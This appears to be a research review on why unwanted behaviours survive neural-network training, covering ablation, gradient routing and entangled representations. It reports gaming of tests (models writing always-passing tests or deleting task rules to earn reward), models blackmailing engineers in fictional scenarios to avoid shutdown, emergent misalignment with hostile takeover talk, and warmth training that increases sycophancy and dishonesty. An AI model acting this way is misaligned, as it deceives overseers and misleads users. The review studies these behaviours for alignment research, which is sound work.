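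Direct evidence of a reversal in a trained network is hard to find. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) report the closest case in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*. They trained a transformer with two attention layers on handwritten characters. Each input contained two characters with their labels, followed by a third character from the same class as one of the first two. The network could find the matching character and copy its label. It could also use the label it had learned for the third character during training, and look for that label in the input.

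The matching strategy appeared first and dominated for a while, but the memory strategy gradually replaced it. This partly supports the removal argument, because long training did remove a strategy that it didn't favour in the end. The matching strategy resembles a temporary hitchhiker, although it wasn't costly, since it lowered the loss when it appeared. Singh and colleagues found that both strategies used the same second-layer heads, and that the matching strategy couldn't emerge quickly unless the memory strategy was slowly developing alongside it.

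After the network changed strategy, it still depended on the first layer's influence on the second. The second layer stayed almost the same, while the first layer's heads changed from attending to the previous item to attending to the current one. At the end of training, the network was right 98.7 per cent of the time on a test of the memory strategy. Singh and colleagues then removed the first layer's influence on where the second layer attended, which came mainly through what the first layer added to each label. Accuracy fell to 57.5 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Removing the first layer's influence on the information that the second layer copied gave 59.3 per cent.

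A network with only one layer can learn the memory strategy, so the dependence wasn't necessary for the task and seems to result from how the network learned the strategy. Jarvis and colleagues' networks may contain similar dependences, because some of their pathways learned to cancel errors that others caused. These experiments make it plausible that an ablation late in training can overstate how much a network originally needed a component, although neither follows a component as it changes from harmful to useful.

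### Confining a behaviour to chosen weights

Developers can use gradient routing to try to separate two behaviours, instead of waiting for training to do it. They decide in advance which weights will learn from which examples, and delete some of those weights afterwards. They can also use gradient routing to test whether two things that a network would normally learn with overlapping weights can be kept apart.

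Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, used it to remove knowledge of Spanish from a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 neurons in each layer for Spanish. On examples labelled as Spanish, they calculated every weight's slope as usual but updated only the reserved weights. On some English examples, they switched the reserved weights off so that the rest of the network learned to work without them. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

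The method still worked when many of the Spanish examples had no label. Unlabelled Spanish text also mostly updated the reserved weights, apparently because those weights already handled Spanish. Less Spanish leaked into the other weights as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. These results suggest that early differences in which weights handle a behaviour can reinforce themselves. This could help to separate two behaviours or keep them together, depending on which weights first handled each one.

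Shilov and colleagues then removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, which took 6 per cent more computing for the same general performance. The removal was hard to undo. The model needed 92 million tokens of further training on biology to recover, about as many as a model that had never seen the material. A model that had learned biology and then gone through a standard unlearning method needed only 13 million.

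Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, scaled the idea to models with five billion parameters. They added a small module to every layer for each of four subjects, including virology and cybersecurity. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the general weights as frozen while a module learns its subject. In the main experiment, however, which used 800 million parameters, the general weights also learned from about half of the batches on those subjects.

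Deleting a module nevertheless worked about as well as never training on the subject. Roland and colleagues measured what a model still knew about a subject by how much ordinary training would give the same loss. When half the training data had no labels, models with the modules deleted performed on those subjects as if they had received 60 per cent of normal training. The figure was 85 per cent for models trained without the labelled examples, because they learned the subjects from the unlabelled examples.

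The deleted knowledge in these experiments was useful during training, so it wasn't a costly behaviour. The results do show that a network can keep some abilities separate with little loss, even though ordinary training would probably mix them. But subjects and languages may be unusually easy to separate. Roland and colleagues and Anthropic both warn that some capabilities may overlap too much for any method to separate cleanly.

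*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests the approach on reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward in a way its developers didn't intend. An eight-billion-parameter model had to combine given numbers into an expression equal to a target value. It wrote both the solution and the test that checked it, so it could cheat by writing a test that always passed. An automatic monitor caught this trick but missed others. When Ward and colleagues used the monitor to penalise the model, it stopped writing tests that always passed, but in about 26 per cent of its answers it removed the rule against reusing numbers instead.

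The routed version added two small sets of neurons to every layer. Answers flagged by the monitor updated only one set, and all other answers updated both. During training, the model cheated on up to 38 per cent of its answers. Deleting the set that had learned from the flagged answers brought cheating of every kind close to zero, and the model's solve rate was still about 16 percentage points higher than before training.

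A comparison run had the same two sets of neurons but let both learn from every answer. After the same deletion, the model solved about as many problems but still cheated on roughly 22 per cent of its answers. Spare weights were therefore not enough to separate the cheating, and the routing made the difference. Because reward hacking earned a reward, ordinary training put no pressure on the model to remove it. The result therefore doesn't show that training would also fail to separate a behaviour that raised the loss.

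It is less certain why the untreated kinds of cheating remained absent. In this task, the model already earned reward from the trick that the monitor caught, so training put little pressure on it to find others. That can't explain every result, because in some smaller tasks the model kept using tricks that the monitor missed, and deletion still reduced them. Ward and colleagues say they have only weak evidence that such tricks drift into the deletable neurons.

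They also trained a 32-billion-parameter model, with and without routing, to imitate examples of programming work, half of which contained cheating. After training, when prompted to cheat, the routed version did so on none of 99 tasks, while the version without routing cheated on about 80 per cent. Without that prompt, both versions rarely cheated, and the one without routing solved more tasks. Each result comes from a single training run.

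Deleting the chosen neurons can also damage the capability. To prevent this, Ward and colleagues regularly trained the model with those neurons switched off. When they left out this step, performance after deletion fell to almost nothing in two of six small tasks and below the untrained model's level in another. The remaining weights may have come to depend on the neurons marked for deletion, or those neurons may have learned part of the task.

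## Unwanted behaviours in language models that share structure with useful ones

Reward hacking survived ordinary training in Ward and colleagues' experiment because it earned a reward. Many reports of entangled representations in language models, in which no simple intervention changes one behaviour without changing another, have a similar limitation. They show that an unwanted behaviour accompanies a useful one, but the unwanted behaviour's survival is not puzzling if it never raised the loss in training. The evidence therefore has to be sorted by whether the unwanted behaviour raised the loss.

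### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security holes. The model then began giving hostile answers to unrelated questions, including wishes to harm people and take over the world, which they called emergent misalignment. As Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, the training data contained no hostile answers. It contained only code, so the fine-tuning loss was the same whether the model answered those unrelated questions kindly or cruelly.

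A network that could easily separate two behaviours will still show the full side effect if the training loss leaves it out. In the two-weight network from earlier, the second weight, $v$, can remove the whole side effect, but training on the capability's loss alone leaves $v$ at 0. The behaviour's loss, $L_B$, then rises to 1 and stays there however long training lasts. If training includes $L_B$ at even a twentieth of its original weight, $L_B$ falls below 0.005 in roughly 2,700 steps at a learning rate of 0.01.

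Emergent misalignment is also less general than the early reports suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, then fine-tuned 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion weights. They trained each model on insecure code and separately on secure code, using two random seeds. The models completed 240 neutral sentences, such as one about what they would do if someone betrayed their trust, and another language model scored the completions. A model counted as misaligned only if the insecure version scored significantly worse than the secure one, since any fine-tuning can erode good behaviour a little. Two very large models, with 235 billion and 671 billion weights, met this test with both seeds. Three models met it with one seed, and seven met it with neither.

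The misalignment usually appeared late in training. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model and looked for the last one with no significant misalignment. In the seven runs that ended in misalignment, this copy had learned 93 per cent of the insecure-coding skill on average, and at least 90 per cent in five of them. For GPT-4o, where they couldn't save copies, cutting the learning rate to 3 per cent of its default removed about three-quarters of the misalignment and kept 98 per cent of the skill. Although a small effect could have gone undetected in the earlier copies, a model can evidently have most of the skill with little or none of the broad misbehaviour.

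Misalignment was harder to avoid when models were trained on reckless medical advice. All 12 models became misaligned, on average after learning only 39 per cent of the task, and no copy saved earlier in training avoided this while keeping 90 per cent of the skill. But the test included sentences about harm and human safety, so some of the misalignment it detected was probably the trained behaviour itself rather than a side effect.

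Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that broad misalignment usually increased as the training loss fell. The loss can keep falling after measured skill levels off, which would explain why misalignment grows after a model has nearly mastered the task. The researchers also fine-tuned a model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice, using several learning-rate schedules, and looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower loss and better general behaviour than the other. The largest such difference in behaviour shrank as they added test questions, as a chance difference would.

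These results are evidence against the idea that further fine-tuning would remove the misalignment. The fine-tuning loss may even favour it indirectly. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work that found general misalignment to be a more efficient and stable solution than misalignment confined to one subject.

### Attention heads in three misaligned models

If narrow training has broad effects because of shared structure, models fine-tuned on different bad examples might change in the same places. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) tested this on three copies of a model with three billion weights, after fine-tuning one on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on extreme-sports recommendations.

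For each copy, they took 50 questions, each with a good and a bad answer, and subtracted the model's average internal activity on the good answers from its average on the bad ones. The result is a direction associated with misalignment. They then inserted the output of one attention head at a time from the fine-tuned copy into the original model and measured how far this moved the original's activity in that direction. Three of the 368 heads ranked in the top five for all three copies. If the rankings were unrelated, the expected number of such heads would be about 0.001.

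Haseeb and Tahir next had each copy answer nine other questions, 16 times each, while they replaced the outputs of its top five heads with those of the original model. For comparison, they did the same with random heads from the same layers. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers:

| Fine-tuned on | No heads replaced | Top five replaced | Random five replaced |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Medical advice | 38.9 | 22.9 | 33.5 |
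| Financial advice | 50.7 | 12.5 | 55.3 |
| Extreme sports | 41.7 | 11.1 | 42.6 |

The chosen heads clearly help produce the misaligned answers. The overlap between the copies is harder to interpret, because all three directions came from the same 50 pairs of answers, which the medical copy wrote. Some heads may also rank highly after almost any fine-tuning, because they strongly affect the layer where Haseeb and Tahir took their measurements.

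A larger gap in the evidence for shared weights is that Haseeb and Tahir compared misaligned models with one another. The explanation requires the misalignment to share weights with something that lowers the fine-tuning loss, which here is giving bad advice on the trained subject. They don't report whether the copies still gave that advice after the heads were replaced. Their only test of an ordinary ability was a set of 30 mathematics questions, on which the replacement changed each copy's score by at most one.

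### Realignment and response length

Realignment experiments come closer to testing persistence. They switch the training answers from bad to good, so continuing to give bad advice on that subject now raises the loss.

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The broad misalignment seemed to vanish after only about 40 safe examples, and the second round of risky advice did not bring it back. On its face, this suggests that a small penalty is enough to undo the shared structure.

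However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again. While learning to give safe advice, the model may also have learned to write long answers, which could have changed its scores on the eight test questions. The original result is therefore poor evidence that misalignment is easy to remove, but the corrected result doesn't show that misalignment would survive sustained training on good answers.

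### The size of the adapter

Most of these experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition called an adapter. If a layer's weights form a matrix $W$ with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, LoRA replaces it with

$$W' = W + BA$$

leaving out a scaling factor. $B$ has $m$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $n$ columns. The number $r$ is the adapter's rank, and the adapter has $r(m+n)$ trainable weights. For a matrix of 5,000 by 5,000, a rank of 2 gives 20,000 trainable weights and a rank of 512 gives about 5.1 million, compared with 25 million in the matrix itself.

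In *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, Cundy (2025) proposed that this restriction causes emergent misalignment. A small adapter may have too little capacity to build new features for writing insecure code. It can lower the loss more easily by amplifying something the model already has, such as a malicious persona that would write such code. A very small adapter would barely change the model, and a large one could learn the coding task directly, so misalignment should peak at an intermediate adapter size.

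Cundy trained adapters of 18 ranks, from 2 to 512, on a coding model with 32 billion weights, with three runs per rank. As the rank increased, the loss on unseen examples of insecure code fell steadily, while average misalignment rose to a peak at a rank of around 50 and then declined. One would expect this pattern if limited capacity forces the task and the misbehaviour to share parameters. The decline also means that a lower loss doesn't always bring more misalignment, although Zhang and colleagues' results might suggest that it does.

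The evidence for the peak is weak, as Cundy acknowledges. Only about 2 per cent of answers were misaligned, and most of the effect came from two questions. Some other questions showed different patterns. Significant misalignment remained at the highest ranks, where the theory predicts little. The scoring excluded incoherent answers, and models with a lower loss more often replied with fragments of code, which tended to count as incoherent. Cundy also stored the weights less precisely at ranks above 192 to save memory, which could have caused part of the decline.

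Even a clear peak would show only that extra capacity makes the misbehaviour less likely to arise as a side effect. It would not show that extra capacity lets training remove a costly behaviour, because the fine-tuning loss did not penalise the misbehaviour at any rank.

### Adding the missing pressure

Developers can make the loss sensitive to the broad misbehaviour by adding examples or penalties during fine-tuning. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues compared four defences in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. The first penalised differences between the model's output probabilities and those of a safe reference model, and the second penalised changes in the model's internal features. The third added an "evil" direction to the model's activity during training, and the fourth mixed in general instruction-following examples.

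Of the four defences, mixing in examples chosen by how much better or worse an aligned model predicted the text than a misaligned one gave the best overall results. This selection favours examples where misalignment should make the most difference to the loss. In the two-weight network, such examples supply the missing gradient on $v$. If broad misalignment and the narrow task depended on exactly the same weights, these examples could not reduce the misalignment without damaging the task. The result makes the absence of a penalty a more likely explanation for emergent misalignment than an unavoidable link to the narrow task, though it doesn't establish that the two are completely separate.

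### Warmth and accuracy

Training a model to be warm can also make it less accurate, and here the training loss may have penalised this side effect from the start. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote the answers in real conversations in a warmer style, then fine-tuned five models on those conversations. An earlier version, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), reports a data set of 1,617 conversations.

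The rewritten answers were supposed to have the same content as the original answers. If they did, preferring a falsehood to a fact stated in the training answer would have raised a model's loss. Error rates still rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions about common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points, or 11.9 when the user expressed sadness. When the user stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than that of the original models.

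Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the link may come from the training text. People often avoid contradicting others when they want to seem kind, so warm language and agreement probably occur together in that text. Strengthening one could then strengthen the other.

But training discouraged errors unevenly. The loss covered facts in the training conversations, while the test questions were about other facts and often included a false belief or an emotional remark. Unless the training data included many similar corrections, the loss did little to discourage the model from agreeing with the user in those cases. The rewriting may also have softened some corrections, in which case the loss would have trained the model towards the softer version.

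Ibrahim and colleagues also rewrote the conversations in a cold, concise style and fine-tuned three of the models on them. Changes in error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, so they attributed the damage to warmth rather than to fine-tuning in general.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, reached a different conclusion by comparing fine-tuning on warm answers with fine-tuning on the original ones. They trained three open models on 15,870 ChatGPT conversations. Training on the original answers lowered Llama's score on mathematics problems by 14 points, while training on the warm answers raised it by 2. Both lowered its score on questions about common misconceptions by 9 points. On trivia, two models scored 4 points lower after training on the warm answers than after training on the originals, but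 the third scored 9 points higher.

Neither control isolates the effect of warmth. A cold, concise style may itself improve accuracy, which would make warmth appear to reduce accuracy more than it does. The unchanged conversations may be poor training data for these models whatever their tone, which could hide a smaller effect of warmth.

A further experiment by Shi and colleagues is more useful here because it trained the models more heavily on the skills being tested. Its 4,803 examples came from ten data sets covering skills such as mathematics, logic, medicine and resisting flattery. In one version GPT-4o wrote every answer warmly, and in the other it adapted the tone to the subject. This time, warm training lowered Llama's score by only 1 point on mathematics and not at all on common misconceptions or trivia. Most of the apparent trade-off between warmth and accuracy disappeared, even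 though the model was no larger.

Honesty was the exception. Shi and colleagues measured it with MASK, a test of whether a model under pressure contradicts beliefs that it expresses when asked separately. The scores below are percentages, and higher is better:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Always warm | Tone adapted to subject |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50 | 27 | 42 |
| Qwen3-8B | 31 | 22 | 51 |
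| DeepSeek-R1 | 68 | 55 | 62 |

The test has only 125 questions, so each score is uncertain by four or five points. Even so, training on uniformly warm answers gave the lowest score for all three models. This is the closest of these findings to a harmful side effect that survives training against it. It still falls short, because GPT-4o wrote the warm answers under instructions to be warm every time. If some of those answers were misleading, copying them lowered the fine-tuned models' loss. Measuring the loss separately on the factual statements in the training answers would show whether dishonesty raised it.

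Shi and colleagues also changed models' tone by varying their instructions, without any training. Telling GPT-4o-mini to be warm in every answer cut its trivia score from 73.2 to 62.0 per cent. Telling it to be warm about emotional matters and direct about facts produced the best trivia score of the eight instructions they tried. The same weights can therefore produce warmth in one conversation and accurate trivia answers in another, even if making the model warmer in general affects both.

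*Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) examines a related trade-off, in which warmer models comply more readily with unsafe requests. If the internal directions for warmth and compliance nearly coincide, moving a model along one also moves it along the other. Fine-tuning reduced the cosine between these directions in all four models. The reduction was large in Llama-3.1-8B, where the cosine had been high, and modest in Mistral and Qwen, where it had been low. One form of training made the models both warmer and safer. Training could therefore change the overlap, which was not a fixed limit on what the models could learn.

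For two other familiar trade-offs, it also matters whether training penalises the unwanted behaviour. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests may start refusing harmless ones, but this raises the loss only if the training data also include harmless requests that look dangerous, paired with helpful answers. Models that learn to write fluently also invent facts. Kalai and colleagues traced this to the pretraining loss itself, and it counts against the model only if later training penalises it.

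### Fractured and entangled representations

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) suggests a general reason to expect side effects, which is that training a network towards a fixed goal tends to produce a "fractured entangled representation". The representation is fractured if the network splits a single concept into disconnected pieces, for example by using separate mechanisms for addition in different contexts. It is entangled if behaviours that should be independent affect one another. In an image generator, the neurons that control hair colour might also change the leaves in the background.

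Kumar and colleagues' evidence comes from small networks that each draw one picture. The network takes the position of a pixel and outputs its colour, so researchers can display the activity of every neuron as a picture too. One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, an online experiment in which people evolved images by choosing the ones they liked. Kumar and colleagues used gradient descent to train another network to draw the same skull. The two drawings matched, but the evolved network had much more orderly internal features. Changing the weights of evolved networks like this one could vary a meaningful part of the picture, but this was much harder in networks with disorganised features.

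Both networks drew the same picture, so they had the same loss on that task. The entanglement did not add to the loss, and minimising the loss did not require removing it. It resembles the incidental sharing of neurons described earlier, which also did no harm on the training data. It becomes a problem only when changing one behaviour also alters another. The hypothesis could therefore help explain emergent misalignment, but it doesn't explain why a behaviour would persist while the loss penalised it.

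Kumar and colleagues don't claim that gradient descent always produces this disorder, and they expect evolutionary methods with a fixed goal to produce something similar. The network that draws the skull may be orderly more because people chose the images in an open-ended way than because it was made without gradients. It is also unclear whether findings from networks that draw one picture apply to language models.

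### Training that changes too little

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports, from work at Anthropic, that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape the character of Claude, the company's language model, often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Entanglement would lead us to expect nearly the opposite, that training one behaviour disturbs many others. The report is a general observation in a post about research plans, not a controlled experiment, but other evidence supports it.

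In one example, models blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. According to the research digest *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights of may and june*, training on similar scenarios suppressed the blackmail but did not reduce misalignment on separate audits. The training penalised the unwanted behaviour, but misbehaviour persisted in situations that the training had not covered.

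OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a similar limit. Training a model on documents about misaligned AI made it less aligned on tests that resembled the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after later training in reasoning. In more realistic conversations and tasks, it made little difference whether the documents had described aligned or misaligned AI.

Bad behaviour can also stay narrow. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment from August 2026 in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on tasks that encouraged cheating. The model cheated on graded tasks but otherwise behaved no worse than the ordinary version, and it still refused to help with a terrorist plot. It stopped refusing only when the researchers made the request look like a graded task. Betley and colleagues similarly found that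 models could learn to write insecure code without broader misalignment if the user had asked for it as part of a cybersecurity class. The context of the training examples seems to matter a great deal to whether misbehaviour spreads.

Lindsey's observation describes a common pattern, but the effects of other training have spread much further. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* reports that rewarding traits such as truthfulness and fairness in a small share of training conversations improved a model on 44 of 53 benchmarks. Training on health conversations alone also reduced reward hacking and deception.

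The fractured entangled hypothesis could explain either outcome, since fracture would keep a change within one context and entanglement would carry it into others. But neither outcome gives the hypothesis much support unless it predicts beforehand which one to expect. Zhang and colleagues have begun to make this kind of prediction for emergent misalignment. A model's internal activity on each test question, recorded before fine-tuning, accounted for 20 to 50 per cent of the variation in how aligned its answers were afterwards.

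## Telling shared weights from other explanations

A costly behaviour can survive training for reasons unrelated to shared weights. Several of these reasons leave similar evidence in the trained network, so a useful test must measure something that differs depending on which explanation is correct.

### Five rival explanations

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The behaviour in fact lowers the loss | Editing it out of the outputs, with the weights unchanged, raises the training loss |
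| Training hardly ever exercises it | Few training examples trigger it, and adding more removes it without harming the capability |
| Training stopped too soon | The loss on the affected examples is still falling, and more of the same training removes it |
| The network is in a poor local optimum | More of the same training doesn't help, but another starting point or learning-rate schedule gives a lower loss and less of the behaviour |
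| Earlier training produced it and nothing since has penalised it | An earlier copy of the network already has it, and the current training loss is the same with or without it |

A local optimum is a setting of the weights from which every small change raises the loss, although a better setting exists further away.

A behaviour that looks costly may in fact lower the loss, which is easy to overlook. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) reports that removing redundant attention heads made language models reproduce much less of their training text word for word, while performance on the benchmark used to choose the heads held steady or improved. Although reciting memorised text looks costly here, it lowers the loss on the memorised passage, so training favoured it whether or not it shared weights with anything else.

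These explanations can also combine with shared weights. A behaviour might share weights with a capability and persist only because the examples that would separate them are rare. Finding shared weights therefore doesn't rule out the other explanations.

### Shared and inseparable weights

A behaviour and a capability can share weights without being inseparable. Whether they share weights depends only on the weights that training happened to reach. They are inseparable only if no setting of the same network's weights gives the capability without the behaviour.

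An invented example shows the difference between shared weights and other explanations. The capability loss is the average loss on examples that need the capability, and the behaviour loss is the average loss on examples where the costly behaviour appears.

| Invented figures | Capability loss | Behaviour loss |
|---|---:|---:|
| Network as trained | 2.00 | 0.60 |
| One component ablated | 2.30 | 0.20 |
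| After targeted training | 2.01 | 0.22 |

Ablation weakens the behaviour and damages the capability, so the component seems to contain shared weights. But targeted training, which penalises the behaviour while continuing to train the capability, shows that the network didn't have to keep the behaviour to keep the capability. It achieves 95 per cent of the reduction in behaviour loss and damages the capability by only 0.01 instead of 0.30. The network is the same size as before, so a hard capacity limit can't explain why the behaviour persisted.

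The correct explanation depends on how common the affected examples are. If they make up 5 per cent of the training data, targeted training lowers the overall loss from 1.930 to about 1.921. The original training had therefore missed a better setting, either because it stopped too soon or because it was stuck. If they make up only 1 per cent, targeted training raises the overall loss from 1.986 to about 1.992, so the original training achieved a lower loss by keeping the behaviour. The dividing line is about 2.6 per cent. A difference of 0.01 in the capability loss could easily be chance, so anyone running this test would need to repeat it with several random seeds.

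### The inner product of the two gradients

The test that takes the least compute is to check for gradient conflict by taking the inner product of the gradients of the capability's loss and the behaviour's loss.

The sizes of the gradients also help separate the explanations, if each group of examples has the same weight as in training. When the behaviour's gradient is close to zero, training is doing little to change the behaviour, which suggests that the affected examples are rare or absent. When the gradient is large and the capability's gradient doesn't oppose it, training probably stopped too soon. But once training has converged, the two gradients cancel, so this test can't distinguish a lack of capacity from a poor local optimum.

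Two tasks can share weights even when the inner product of their gradients is zero. If the gradients are (1, 1) and (1, −1), both weights affect both losses, but the inner product is 1 − 1 = 0. *Frequency Switching Mechanism for Parameter-Efficient Multi-Task Learning* (2026) reports nearly orthogonal gradients from different tasks on weights that all the tasks shared. Training on one task can also harm performance on another when the inner product is near zero. In *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction* (2025), the cosines between the tasks' gradients were close to zero or slightly negative. Yet as the number of training examples for electrical resistivity rose from 5,000 to about 52,000, the share of variation in hardness that the network could predict fell from 87 to 67 per cent. The growing imbalance between the tasks may have caused this drop without much conflict in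 gradient direction.

The result also depends on the training method and on when and how one measures it. *Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks* (2026) found that gradient cosines varied more when two tasks partly agreed, in part because one of the gradients can be very small near a compromise. It calls the overlap of gradients a "local diagnostic". Zhu and colleagues argue that imitation training keeps the shared part of the gradient that reinforcement learning cancels, so the same two tasks can look aligned under imitation training and unrelated under reinforcement learning.

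Zhang and Cheng (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning*, trained networks to predict several properties of the same molecules, such as different kinds of toxicity. Gradient similarity predicted fairly well whether training on two properties together would help, with a correlation of 0.71. But when they reduced the share of molecules that two tasks had in common to below about 30 per cent, the relationship between gradient similarity and the real similarity of the properties became indistinguishable from noise.

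A costly behaviour and a beneficial capability usually fall below that line, because the behaviour does harm on different examples from those where the capability helps. Gradients from separate examples can still carry information about how tasks are related, although Zhang and Cheng claim they carry none. Two random halves of one data set share no examples, but their gradients usually point in much the same direction. With different examples, however, a negative cosine might reflect a difference in the kind of text rather than a conflict over the behaviour, so a sensible precaution is to compare it with the cosine from similar text in which the behaviour doesn't appear.

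### Ablation scored on both losses

Ablation is a more direct test. A component may contain shared weights if removing it changes both the behaviour and the capability, but is unlikely to if removing it changes only the behaviour.

Two tasks that depend on the same component may still use different weights within it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compared six tasks in five language models, including addition and school science questions. For each task, it identified the most important attention heads and blocks of neurons. Removing a task's own set reduced accuracy on it by only 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points more than removing another task's set, depending on how the researchers had measured importance. With sets of individual neurons, the difference was 27 to 29 points. The tasks therefore appeared to share much of the network at the level of heads and blocks, but little at the level of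 individual neurons. This is possible because each block contains thousands of neurons.

Overlap between two sets of components also needs a baseline. In the same study, the sets that one method found for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56 (1 means identical), while the sets that two methods found for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found average overlaps between 0.30 and 0.66 for different versions of a single task. Without such comparisons, an overlap of 0.4 between the components for a behaviour and those for a capability is hard to interpret.

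Some newer methods divide up the weights themselves. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weight matrices of a language model with 67 million weights into simple pieces that add up to the original. They trained the pieces so that only a few were needed for any given input. Removing any combination of the others should leave the output almost unchanged, even when an adversary picks the combination to do the most damage. The pieces in attention layers typically spanned several heads, which suggests that a head is the wrong unit for deciding whether two behaviours share weights. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) adds a check on such methods, comparing the side effects of editing chosen pieces with those of editing random ones. If a behaviour and a capability relied on the same piece, that would be much better evidence for shared weights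 than ablating a head can provide. However, the model Bushnaq and colleagues used is tiny by current standards.

#### Values the network never meets

Much of the damage after an ablation can come from the unfamiliar replacement value. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* measured this in GPT-2 Small, using sentences like the one about Mary and John. For the median component, substituting the least harmful constant caused only 11 per cent as much damage as substituting zero, and 33 per cent as much as substituting the component's average.

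In the invented example, the lower ratio would reduce the rise in capability loss from 0.30 to about 0.03. Most of the apparent harm from removing the component would then come from how the researcher removed it.

Using realistic values for each part of the network doesn't fully solve this. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a simple geometric reason. Suppose a network's normal activity on two neurons stays within a distance of 1 from (0, 0). The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both within this limit, but taking the first value from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre. This is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but it can also activate pathways that the network doesn't normally use, and these may produce exactly the output the researcher expected.

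#### Parts that compensate

Self-repair can hide an ablated component's contribution to the capability. In the invented example, the capability loss might rise to 2.02 instead of 2.30, and the component would seem to contribute only to the behaviour.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, look for dormant backups by removing a set of components and then measuring which of the others have become more important. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu disagree that the backups are dormant. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), they argue that what looks like a response to the ablation is usually opposition that was there all along. They studied how four language models judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the preference for the right answer. The researchers varied the signal from these neurons gradually and measured how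 much each of 81 later units contributed to that preference. For 68 of them, the contribution $E$ was close to a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = c + \gamma\lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is 1 when the signal is normal, 0 when it carries no information about the answer, and −1 when it is reversed. $\gamma$ was negative in 52 of the 68 units, so these units supported the right answer more as the signal weakened.

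A unit with $c = 0.5$ and $\gamma = -1.5$ (invented values) contributes −1.0 in normal operation, 0.5 when the signal carries no information and 2.0 when the signal is reversed. The apparent compensation is 1.5 with the uninformative signal and 3.0 with the reversed one, although the unit follows the same rule throughout. Setting a neuron to zero or to its average gives $\lambda$ a different value for each input, so researchers who do this don't control which effect they are measuring.

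A unit like this also resembles a costly component, because it normally works against the right answer and removing it would strengthen that answer. Ahmad and colleagues included only statements that the models already judged correctly, so their results don't show whether such units help when a model is wrong, as Wang and colleagues guessed the suppressing heads in GPT-2 Small do.

Both accounts of compensation may be partly right. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads from a small Pythia model, one at a time. Backup heads then contributed more, and heads that suppress copied words almost stopped suppressing them. Cutting only the direct connection to the backup heads didn't reproduce their response. Ahmad and colleagues' evidence comes mainly from one task, in which the model's answer is a single word.

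A trade-off in the scores can also arise without shared weights. Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) removed six heads from a classifier that detects attempts to hijack a language model with hidden instructions. The classifier then missed 257 attacks it had previously caught, but correctly passed 50 more harmless prompts. Making it slightly less likely to answer "attack" would have the same effect, even if detecting attacks and recognising harmless prompts used different weights.

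#### Lucky components

A search over many components will find some that seem to matter only by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from an experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people. Standard analyses that did not correct for the number of regions tested found parts of its brain that appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The paper shows that methods for explaining neural networks can produce similarly plausible findings in networks with random weights. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) gives the example of 512 interventions, of which about 26 would appear significant at the usual 5 per cent threshold even if none had any effect.

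One safeguard is to use separate test questions, as Nguyen and colleagues did, and another is to compare the chosen heads with random sets of heads. In all three of Haseeb and Tahir's models, replacing the heads they had chosen reduced misalignment more than replacing any of ten random sets. If the chosen heads were no different from random ones, this would happen about once in 11 tries for one model and, if the results were independent, about once in 1,331 for all three.

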